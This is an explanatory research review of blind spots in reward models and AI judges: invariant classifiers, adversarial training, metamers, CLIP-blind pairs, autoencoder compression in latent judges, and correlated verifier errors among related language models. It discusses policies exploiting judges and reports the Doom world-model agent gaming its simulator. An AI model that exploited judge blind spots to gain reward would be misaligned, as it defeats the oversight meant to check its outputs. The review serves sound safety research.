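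A hand-written classifier can have perfect accuracy and still fail in this way. To tell a sphere of radius 1 from a sphere of radius 10, it measures a point's distance from the center using only 99 of the 100 coordinates. The missing coordinate contributes about 1% of the squared distance on average, so the classifier measures about 0.995 instead of 1, or 9.95 instead of 10, and easily tells the spheres apart. But changing the ignored coordinate of an inner point to about 10 moves the point to the outer sphere while the measured distance stays below 1. Ordinary test points almost never look like this, so a test set does not reveal the problem.

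On ImageNet and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the nuisance variables determined almost everything a person would see. When the researchers combined one image's scores with another image's nuisance variables, the new image looked like the second but kept the scores of the first. They could therefore attach nearly any content to any set of scores. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed exactly the same while the subject of the picture changed completely.

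Invertible networks are unusual, so the researchers repeated the attack on ResNet-152, a conventional ImageNet classifier. Since they could not run it backwards, they started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps, with no limit on the size of the change, until its scores approached those of another image. The scores matched only approximately, but the network failed in the same way.

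### The blindness is in the readout

The invertible network's full output determines the image, so the encoder loses no information about it. The classifier does not respond to some changes in the image because it uses only a few of the numbers in that output.

Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed this by training a new classifier on only the MNIST network's nuisance variables, which the original classifier ignored. The new classifier misread 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the original's 0.39%.

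The blind spots a judge would inherit from such a network depend on where its reward head attaches. A head that reads the class scores cannot distinguish A from its altered version, but one that reads the full output could learn to distinguish any two images. Most encoders fall between these cases because they discard some detail before any head reads their output.

The paper blames the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a classifier for giving the correct class a high probability. For an invertible network, the information that an image x carries about its class y splits into two parts:

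I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Minimizing cross-entropy increases the first part. Once the class scores predict the training labels well, the loss no longer pushes the network to move the remaining evidence about the class out of z_n. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models probably has the same weakness, because once the head uses one reliable cue for the preferred output, learning another lowers the loss only a little.

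Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds an opponent. A second classifier tries to predict the class from the nuisance variables, and the network trains to make it fail. Let p be the probability that the class scores give the correct class, and q the probability that the second classifier gives it. The network minimizes, and the second classifier maximizes,

−log p + log q

In practice, the researchers also added a term that encourages the two groups of variables to be independent. They prove that if the nuisance variables contain no information about the class, the class scores keep all the class information in the image, even on certain altered data. They assume that the alteration does not make the nuisance variables informative again, and that the two groups together reveal nothing about the class beyond what each reveals separately.

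With this loss, swapping nuisance variables on MNIST changed a digit's style but not its identity, and accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. The error of a classifier trained on the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, which the paper describes as removing most of the class information. This overstates the result, since random guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%. The network therefore did not meet the theorem's condition of zero information.

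In a harder test, the researchers added shortcuts to the MNIST training images. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed each digit's class, and the test images lacked the pixel. The invertible network misread 57.1% of test digits after ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. In another version, each digit class had its own background texture during training, and the researchers shuffled the textures for testing. The new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. So the loss helps when a network would otherwise rely on a shortcut instead of the digit itself, but the error rate remains high.

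### Training for robustness can enlarge blind spots

The standard defense against perturbation-based examples is adversarial training, in which developers alter each training image slightly to fool the network, then train the network to give the original answer anyway. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this can worsen the opposite failure, where the image changes meaningfully but the network's response doesn't. In the extreme, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to small changes but also fails to respond to large ones.

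Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into a general argument. Whenever a distance measure disagrees with human judgment, as simple pixel distances do, some image x is closer to an image x₂ of a different class than to an image x₁ of its own class. A classifier that ignores all changes to x up to the distance of x₁ also ignores the change to x₂, which it should notice. A classifier with a smaller radius of robustness may misclassify x₁, so no single radius prevents both errors. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

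Both papers tested the idea on MNIST. Their program took a digit, searched for a training digit of another class that nearly matched it after a small rotation, shift or resizing, and copied part of the difference into the original. Forty people then labeled the results. One attack could change any pixel but tried to change few. People saw a different digit in 55 of its 100 images, and those 55 differed from the originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average. Another attack could change every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and people saw a different digit in 21 of its 100 images.

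The table shows how often each network agreed with people about the new digit after a successful alteration, as Tramèr and colleagues reported. On unaltered digits, every network agreed with people 99% of the time. An asterisk marks a change outside the range the defense was designed to resist.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
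| No defense | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defense | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, limit on overall change | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. But the samples are small, and in the 2019 version of the few-pixel test the undefended network scored 54%, slightly below two of the defended ones. Better evidence comes from networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against steadily larger perturbations. As the training perturbations grew, the networks agreed less often with people on the altered digits.

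The researchers also broke a defense whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the network's correct answer. The proof was sound, but the designers had assumed that such changes never alter which digit an image shows. On 100 digits altered automatically, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's answers 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched people's answers 12% of the time.

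Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to cues that predict a class in a tidy dataset but have little to do with what people mean by that class. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to an image hardly affect that number. Rotating and shifting the training images made such cues less useful and improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

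A reward model could face the same conflict. A faint grid changes each pixel only slightly, so training a reward model to give the same score to all images within a small pixel distance would also teach it to ignore the grid. These experiments used digit classifiers, so this prediction about reward models still needs testing.

### Whether other networks share the same invariances

A second judge would be little help if unrelated networks ignored the same things. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using networks for vision and hearing. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural image or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity there. They called the result a model metamer.

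Matching a network's activations at one layer is a stricter condition than matching its class scores, because all later layers then match too. A reward head attached to that layer would also produce the same score.

People sorted the visual metamers into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. They recognized metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last layers of all ten standard visual networks. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise, although the network still classified them the same way as the originals. Two speech-recognition networks and four visual networks trained without labels showed the same pattern.

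The researchers then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across layers and networks, other networks largely recognized the same metamers that people did. Most of the invariances that people don't share were therefore specific to one network, which is encouraging for checking a judge with a separately trained one.

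The finding is less informative about judges built from the policy. An exact copy of a network has the same invariances, but Feather and colleagues did not measure how much fine-tuning a copy changes them. The closest evidence comes from the hearing networks, which all began with the same fixed model of the inner ear. Metamers from the standard speech network transferred to other networks better than those from its visual counterpart, and the researchers suggest the shared first stage may be why. Sharing a frozen autoencoder between a policy and a judge is similar. But the comparison is between hearing and vision, which differ in many other ways.

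Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, both for people and for other networks. Tramèr and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with a different test. They allowed only small changes to the image and checked the network's final choice of class, while Feather and colleagues matched activity inside the network and let the image change without limit. Adversarial training seems to remove many invariances to drastic changes while adding some to small but meaningful ones. For a judge of image quality, the added invariances may matter more.

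### Photographs that CLIP confuses

An image generator is unlikely to produce noise-like metamers, so confusions between natural photographs are more relevant. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) searched another collection in a similar way, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.55.

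*Eyes Wide Shut?* uses the pairs to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The test, called MMVP, has 150 pairs of images and one question about each image, such as which way a dog is facing. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing earns 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Most of the models tested scored below 25% on pairs. GPT-4V and Gemini did better but remained far behind people.

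The failures fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. The researchers made a second test with 15 pairs per group and ran it on ten versions of CLIP that differed in size and training data. Larger versions improved clearly on color and on the state of objects, but the other seven groups stayed hard. On orientation, no version, including one with 5 billion parameters, matched more than 27% of pairs correctly. Networks that share no trained weights can therefore still share blind spots if they were trained on similar data for a similar goal, so a different CLIP would be a weak safeguard as a second judge.

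The vision-language models built on CLIP tended to fail where CLIP failed. Across the nine groups, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and of InstructBLIP each correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. The researchers interpreted this as the models inheriting CLIP's weaknesses. But nine groups is a small sample, and some kinds of question may be hard for any network.

Adding DINOv2's features was a more direct test. When the language model received features from both encoders, the original LLaVA's score rose from 5.5% to 16.7% of pairs, but the newer LLaVA-1.5's score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%. Moving from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5, with CLIP as the only encoder and the same image resolution, had raised the score from 6.0% to 24.7%, so improving the part that reads CLIP's output helped more than adding a second encoder.

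### Detail that survives in part of the encoder

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) examined that reading step by comparing CLIP with three vision-language models that use the same CLIP encoder with frozen weights. On a version of MMVP adapted for matching images with captions, CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V got 50.0%.

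The gap was wider for photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP got 1.9% of these pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. CLIP scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because it tends to choose the same caption for both images, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

CLIP's encoder produces one vector that summarizes the whole image and 576 that each represent a small patch. CLIP compares images with text using only the summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, its accuracy on the left–right pairs was 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for an otherwise similar version that received the patch vectors. The patch vectors retained the objects' positions, but the summary vector had either lost them or held them in a form the language model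 could not use.

They also tried to teach CLIP the distinction by training it on LLaVA-1.5's data, with added wrong captions that swapped "left" and "right", while keeping the image encoder frozen. CLIP's accuracy on the pairs fell from 1.9% to 1.0%. Training the image encoder as well did not help SigLIP, a similar model. Giving CLIP the patches together with their positions raised its accuracy to 22.3%, still just below chance.

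If the reward head reads only a summary vector, it may learn nothing from comparisons that isolate a flaw, the usual remedy for a judge that ignores one, even though the encoder holds the needed detail elsewhere. A developer could keep the encoder and change what the head reads, but the head may also need a design that can combine information from many image patches.

More recent work also attributes much of the failure to processing after the encoder. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models do far worse on visual tasks than a direct readout of their own encoders, and identified the language model's use of the visual information as the bottleneck. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training by masking the image to highlight the regions the models already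 attended to in their deeper layers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* was right that models built on CLIP miss details that CLIP's summary misses, but the encoder causes less of the failure than the paper suggested.

Newer models still have visual blind spots. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed fine visual evidence from test images and found that vision-language models' answers changed less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest. Sometimes the answer stayed the same while the model's internal support for it weakened. That weakening would not show if a judge reported only its verdict, but it might if the judge also reported a probability.

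On the three broad groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84%. GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%. The benchmark does not reuse the CLIP-blind pairs, so these scores do not show whether the newer models still fail on them.

### From constructed images to trained policies

Every image in these experiments came from a search or from manual editing, and nobody trained a policy against the networks. The experiments show that blind spots exist, but not how often a generator's outputs would fall into them.

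Metameric sampling and the metamer method also have an advantage that a policy in training lacks, because they start from a target response and can change the image in any way that matches it. The policy receives only a score, and the pre-image result shows that this score is the same for every image in the same pre-image.

CLIP-blind pairs are real photographs, so they are closer to what a generator might produce. But the researchers kept only the pairs that passed their thresholds and then wrote questions about the differences they could see, so a score of 25% on the resulting test does not mean that CLIP confuses three-quarters of ordinary images.

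A search can fail to find such images even when they exist. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, while a person editing by hand did so in 88%. To test a judge of generated images, it would be more useful to start with the generator's own outputs. Researchers could collect outputs from before and after training the generator against the judge, find pairs with nearly equal scores, and have people check how often one image in a pair is clearly worse.

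## What encoders discard and what they keep

Researchers can measure what an encoder loses by compressing an ordinary image, rebuilding it from its code and comparing the result with the original. These tests show that image autoencoders lose small text and small faces first, and that newer autoencoders lose much less than older ones. By contrast, a language model's internal states almost certainly preserve every token of a text, although a reward head may be unable to use all of that information.

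### How far an autoencoder compresses

A color image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. A typical autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold, to a grid of 64 × 64 positions, and stores a few numbers, called channels, at each position. With 4 channels the code has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image. With 16 channels it has 65,536, or 12 times fewer.

The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder uses 4 channels, according to *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists 16 channels for the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and several other models.

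These ratios overstate the loss, because neighboring pixels are usually similar and an encoder can use that similarity to compress them. A code value also usually takes 16 bits, compared with 8 for a pixel value, so the reduction in bits is 24-fold and 6-fold. But there are still far more possible images than codes, so some images must share a code.

Training determines which details an encoder keeps. Developers usually train the encoder and decoder together to reduce three kinds of error: differences in pixels between the original and rebuilt images, differences in the features a pretrained network extracts from them, and how easily an opposing network can distinguish the two. The last encourages detail that looks real, whether or not it matches the original. A decoder can therefore replace lost detail with a plausible substitute, which is acceptable for grass but a mistake for a word on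 a sign.

### Which details disappear

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in text and faces separately. They passed 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text, mostly single words, through each autoencoder, then had a text-recognition program read the rebuilt words. A word counted as correct only if every letter was right, including its case. They had already removed words that the program misread in the original images. For 17,700 faces, they used a face-recognition network to score how similar each rebuilt face was to the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

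The table gives results at 512 × 512. Characters in small text are about 5 to 10 pixels across, and small faces are about 25 to 50. The top row shows the effect of resizing the images without compressing them.

| Autoencoder | Channels | Small text read correctly | Medium text | Large text | Small-face similarity | Large-face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | – | 92.5% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
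| SDXL | 4 | 16.5% | 62.9% | 91.2% | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 16 | 56.6% | 91.6% | 97.3% | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 16 | 70.3% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 0.71 | 0.98 |

More channels probably explain much of the improvement over SDXL, but not all of it, since FLUX scores 14 points higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 on small text even though their codes are the same size.

Resolution matters as much as the choice of autoencoder. Characters that span 1–2% of the image count as small at 512 × 512 and as medium at 1024 × 1024. Doubling the resolution raises the share of these characters that are read correctly from 16.5% to 75.8% with SDXL, and from 70.3% to 96.8% with FLUX.

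Average error can hide these losses. At 256 × 256, the UniTok autoencoder preserved 45% of words, while SDXL's preserved only 34% despite having a smaller average pixel error. Small text covers too few pixels to affect the average much. A developer who picks an autoencoder by its average error could therefore give a latent judge a blind spot without noticing.

*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests fine texture with 100 images full of patterns and small details. At 1024 × 1024, the typical error was equivalent to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 for FLUX's autoencoder and 3 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's. Few people would notice errors that small in a photograph, but a faint grid might be no stronger than the errors themselves. Both autoencoders also got fewer than 0.2% of characters wrong when reconstructing pages of small English text.

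In the same test, FLUX's error rate on Chinese text was 12%, but this is probably a poor measure of the autoencoder. The rebuilt pages differed from the originals by less than one brightness level on average, so most of the errors likely came from the language model that read them.

Some generators use discrete codes, in which each position holds an entry from a fixed list. These codes usually lose more. The early VQGAN reduces a 256 × 256 image to 256 entries from a list of 16,384. At 14 bits per entry, the code has 3,584 bits, about 439 times fewer than the image. Wu and colleagues found that only 3% of large words survived. The best discrete autoencoder in Lin and colleagues' texture test had an error of about 7 brightness levels. *InsightTok* (2026) proposed a discrete autoencoder designed to preserve text and faces.

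The risk to a latent judge therefore depends heavily on its autoencoder. The LRM judge for Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 4-channel codes. DiNa-LRM, which Liu and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion 3.5, scores 16-channel codes, so it should miss less.

### How the loss reaches a latent judge

Compression affects a latent judge differently when the judge is learning from people and when it is scoring the policy.

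During reward training, people compare finished pictures, but the reward model receives only the autoencoder's codes for them. Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 such comparisons with the autoencoder frozen. Suppose two pictures differ only in whether a small sign is legible, 90% of people prefer the legible one, and both pictures have the same code. The reward model must give both the same score, so it predicts 50%, for an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69. A model that could tell the pictures apart would predict 90% and reach 0.33, so the shared code adds loss that acts as noise in training.

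The judge may also penalize whatever tends to accompany the flaw, as in the example of vivid images with the grid. If generators often garble small signs, the policy could learn to leave signs out.

So far there is little sign that working from a compressed representation reduces accuracy much on ordinary comparisons. On held-out pairs from its training collection, DiNa-LRM matched human preferences 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for HPSv3, a leading judge that works on pixels. Across four collections, DiNa-LRM averaged 71.5% and HPSv3 averaged 74.8%. The two judges also differ in size and backbone, so the gap can't be attributed to compression alone. A judge can also do well on such tests while missing flaws that rarely decide a comparison.

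DiNa-LRM also loses information by mixing random noise into a code before scoring it. By default, the noise has a weight of 0.4 and the code 0.6. Accuracy was highest at moderate noise levels, but the noise can mask a faint pattern that survived compression. Averaging many scores of the same code, each with fresh noise, might recover some of the pattern.

During policy training, the generator produces the code directly, so no information is lost to compression, but the judge never receives the decoded image. The decoder was trained on codes of real images, and an unusual code may cause it to add a flaw that never appeared in the judge's training data. Zheng and colleagues note that standard decoders tolerate small random errors because they train on slightly noisy codes. That tolerance might not extend to codes that optimization has pushed consistently in one direction.

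To teach the judge about flaws that the decoder adds, developers could have people rate the policy's decoded pictures, then train the judge on those ratings and the codes that produced the pictures.

### An early case from world models

A world model is a network that learns to simulate an environment so that an agent can practice in the simulation. In a 2018 experiment on world models, an autoencoder compressed video-game frames of 12,288 numbers to 32 numbers for a racing game and 64 for the shooting game Doom. The autoencoder learned only to rebuild frames recorded during random play, with no information about the goal of either game. It reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls, which had no bearing on play, but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in the racing game.

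The racing agent still solved the game, averaging 906 points against the 900 needed. It also used the world model's memory of earlier frames, and scored only 632 without it. But the reward came from the game itself, so it did not depend on what the autoencoder had preserved, whereas a reward model that judges latent representations has no such outside reference.

In Doom, the agent trained entirely on codes, and a learned simulator determined whether it survived. It found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. With the simulator's randomness turned down, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 frames in simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent acting at random. The researchers attributed this to errors in the simulator's predictions, and increasing its randomness raised average survival in the real game to 1,092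 frames. The worst failure in these experiments therefore came from optimizing against an inaccurate simulator rather than from detail lost in compression.

### Why text is different

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers called hidden states. A reward head usually reads the hidden state at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different token sequences almost surely produce different last-token states, a property called injectivity.

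The proof compares two different sequences, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state of a model with parameters θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖ r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) ‖²

which is zero only if the two states are identical. Every step in the network is a smooth function of a kind called real-analytic, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters that separate s from s′. Random starting parameters then have zero probability of making the states identical. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so training preserves the result. There are finitely many sequences up to a given length, so it holds for all of them at once.

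The theorem assumes random initialization from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions and a finite number of gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. Its conclusion can fail if, for example, two tokens start with exactly the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no match in any model, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the 10 texts with the closest states, appended every possible next token to each and compared the resulting states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no match.

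The researchers also recovered input text from hidden states. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm tests candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, then moves on to the next token. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But the algorithm needs the states at every position. Recovering a text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one text fits the states.

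Injectivity only requires different inputs to produce different states, however small the difference. Digital images are also finite in number, so a similar argument might well apply to an image encoder that computed with unlimited precision. In practice, image encoders and language models differ in how much room their representations have for the input. A 512 × 512 image takes 6.3 million bits, while a 4-channel code stored at 16 bits per number has 262,144. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the same precision. A token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the state has room for any sequence of up to about 3,900 tokens, and for much longer passages of ordinary prose, which is far more predictable than random tokens.

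When a judge reads text of ordinary length, the encoder is therefore unlikely to have discarded the information needed to detect a flaw. If the judge misses one, it is probably because the reward head cannot use that information or never learned to.

### Information that a head can use

Information can be present in a representation in a form that a small head cannot use. One way to measure usable information is to choose a type of head and compare its lowest possible prediction loss with and without the representation:

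usable information = lowest loss without it − lowest loss with it

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an image has a grid exactly when the two differ. Together the numbers determine whether the grid is present, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. A linear head, which can only weight the numbers and add them, can use none of that information, because each number on its own is equally common with and without the grid. A head that can multiply the two numbers can use the full bit. Later processing cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), but it can make information easier to use.

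Zheng and colleagues trained linear heads to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A head given codes from the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder was right about 8% of the time, while one given features from DINOv2 was right 84.5% of the time. The autoencoder's codes still contain the subject of the photograph, since anyone can recognize it once the decoder has rebuilt the picture, but in a form that a linear head can barely use.

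Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe of a language model's hidden states fails, the reason is not missing information. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than it seems.

Fine-tuning the backbone could make such information easier to use, but it may add little when the reward head is already capable. Liu and colleagues' reward head is a small transformer that combines features from several layers. It agreed with people 70.3% of the time on average with the backbone frozen, and 71.5% after light fine-tuning.

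### What tokenization hides

The injectivity theorem applies to token sequences, so it does not cover anything that happens before the model receives them. Some tokenizers convert text to lowercase or merge repeated spaces. Two texts that differ only in those ways then become the same token sequence, and no later layer can distinguish them.

Most large language models use tokenizers that preserve the text exactly but make its spelling hard for the model to use. A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the model three index numbers. These numbers determine the letters, but the model has to learn from other text how each token is spelled. A judge and a policy that share a tokenizer may therefore both be weak at counting letters or checking a rhyme.

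Texts that look identical to a reader can also differ in their tokens, because the same word can often be built from different tokens. If a judge scores the policy's tokens directly, an unusual way of splitting a word could change the score even though the text is the same. Converting the answer to plain text and tokenizing it again would prevent this.

People may rate an answer after software has turned its markup into tables and equations, while the judge receives only the markup. The two versions differ much as an image code differs from its decoded picture. One misplaced symbol might ruin a table on screen but change the judge's input by a single token.

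### Generators that work in a vision encoder's features

Some recent image generators replace the usual autoencoder with a vision encoder trained to understand images. Zheng and colleagues call this design a representation autoencoder. They freeze an encoder such as DINOv2 and train only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The generator then learns to produce those features.

This removes most of the numerical compression. For a 256 × 256 image, the base version of DINOv2 produces 768 numbers at each of 256 positions, or 196,608 in total, which is exactly as many as the image contains. Any loss therefore comes mainly from what the encoder learned to ignore. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) explains that DINOv2 learns by comparing whole images and filling in hidden patches, while SigLIP learns by matching images with their captions. Neither encoder's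 training directly requires it to preserve the exact shape of small letters.

The features still preserve enough for good reconstructions. Zheng and colleagues measured quality with rFID, which compares the overall statistics of a set of rebuilt images with those of the originals. Lower scores are better. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder scored 0.62, DINOv2 0.49, and MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, 0.16. But because rFID doesn't compare each image with its original, a decoder can score well by inventing realistic detail instead of recovering what was there.

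Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, extended the design to generators that follow written prompts, using SigLIP-2. Their autoencoder was weakest on images of text, where its rFID of 1.62 was better than SDXL's 2.06 but much worse than FLUX's 0.64.

The choice of layer also affects how much detail survives. The original design uses only the encoder's final layer. A later version averages several layers, because earlier ones hold fine spatial structure and deeper ones hold meaning (*Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, 2026). In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), averaging 23 layers gave the best reconstructions, but averaging 7 gave the best generated images. Features chosen for the best generated images therefore lose some detail that other features would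 keep, and a judge that shares them lacks that detail too.

Tong and colleagues built such a judge. Their system includes a language model that guides the generator and can interpret SigLIP-2 features. For each prompt, the generator produced up to 32 candidates as features. The researchers gave these features to the language model without decoding them and asked whether the image matched the prompt. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score and kept the best 4. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, selecting from 32 candidates raised the result from 53.2 to 64.3 with a small language model and from 55.5 to 67.8 with a larger one.

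This is good evidence that a judge working in the generator's own feature space can assess what an image contains. GenEval is not designed to measure texture or lettering, so we can infer little about either from this result. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished candidates, not to train the generator, so the experiment did not test for over-optimization.

In their decoder experiments, they froze the encoder and trained one decoder only on ImageNet photographs and another on a broader collection that included rendered text. The rFID on images of text was 2.64 for the first decoder and 1.62 for the second. The same features can produce noticeably worse lettering with one decoder than with the other, but a judge that scores only the features would give both pictures the same score.

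## How often related language models miss the same errors

A language model's internal states preserve nearly all of the text it reads, so when two related models miss the same mistake, the evidence of it is probably still present in both. They may still share whatever leads them to ignore it. Researchers have tested this by having models grade fixed answers, without training a policy on the grades. Related models overlap more in their errors than unrelated ones do, but unrelated models also overlap a lot. Shared weights could produce this overlap, but so could common training data, similar ability or a familiar writing style.

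### Checking a relative's answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers, including Sudoku, mathematics and social science. Each model served both as a solver, which answers the problem, and as a verifier, which reasons about the problem and a proposed answer without an answer key, then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared how models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

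Their main measure is verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the solver's answers that are correct

A verifier's gain is the improvement in accuracy when the solver keeps producing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are correct and the gain is 22 percentage points. If the verifier instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it accepts 24 of them and the gain falls to 9 points. A verifier that accepts every answer has no gain, even though its judgments would be 90% accurate for a solver that is right 90% of the time.

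The researchers tested the measure by running the procedure with 144 solver–verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better at ten attempts than at three.

The gains from checking answers were smallest when models checked their own and largest when they checked those of other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern in the two Qwen families compared before and after it.

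Self-checking may also have done poorly because some models had already checked their work while writing their solutions. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after a first check are mostly ones the model cannot find, so a second check adds little.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether similarity itself matters. They paired the three smallest models from each of four families, giving 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairs, and used a separate text encoder to measure how similar the two models' solutions were. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Gain also fell significantly as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs, but gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a clear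 trend.

A second measure of similarity is the average log-likelihood per token that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. Across families, when this measure was 0.1 higher, the share of wrong answers accepted was about 4.6 percentage points higher and gain was 1.8 points lower. Within families, the same increase went with a 2.4-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, but gain also rose by 0.4 points.

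The second measure, which uses log-likelihood, is probably more reliable here. Two strong models may write similar solutions simply because both are usually right, and a strong solver leaves a verifier less room to improve its results. The researchers removed most of this effect from the log-likelihood measure by subtracting each solver's average across verifiers, but differences in ability among the verifiers could still matter.

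The study also counts 18 pairs of closely related models as cross-family. Each pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a DeepSeek model, but the DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek's output. This probably makes the gap between same-family and cross-family checking look smaller than it is.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer. The average was 42% on HuggingFace, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% on Helm, compared with 33%. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and correlated the models' deviations from human ratings with each other.

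The researchers used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to the overlap. The last row of the table combines three of their estimates. One standard deviation is a typical distance from the average accuracy.

| | HuggingFace (349 models) | Helm (71 models) | Résumés (20 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average accuracy, different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
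| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.08 | not available | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

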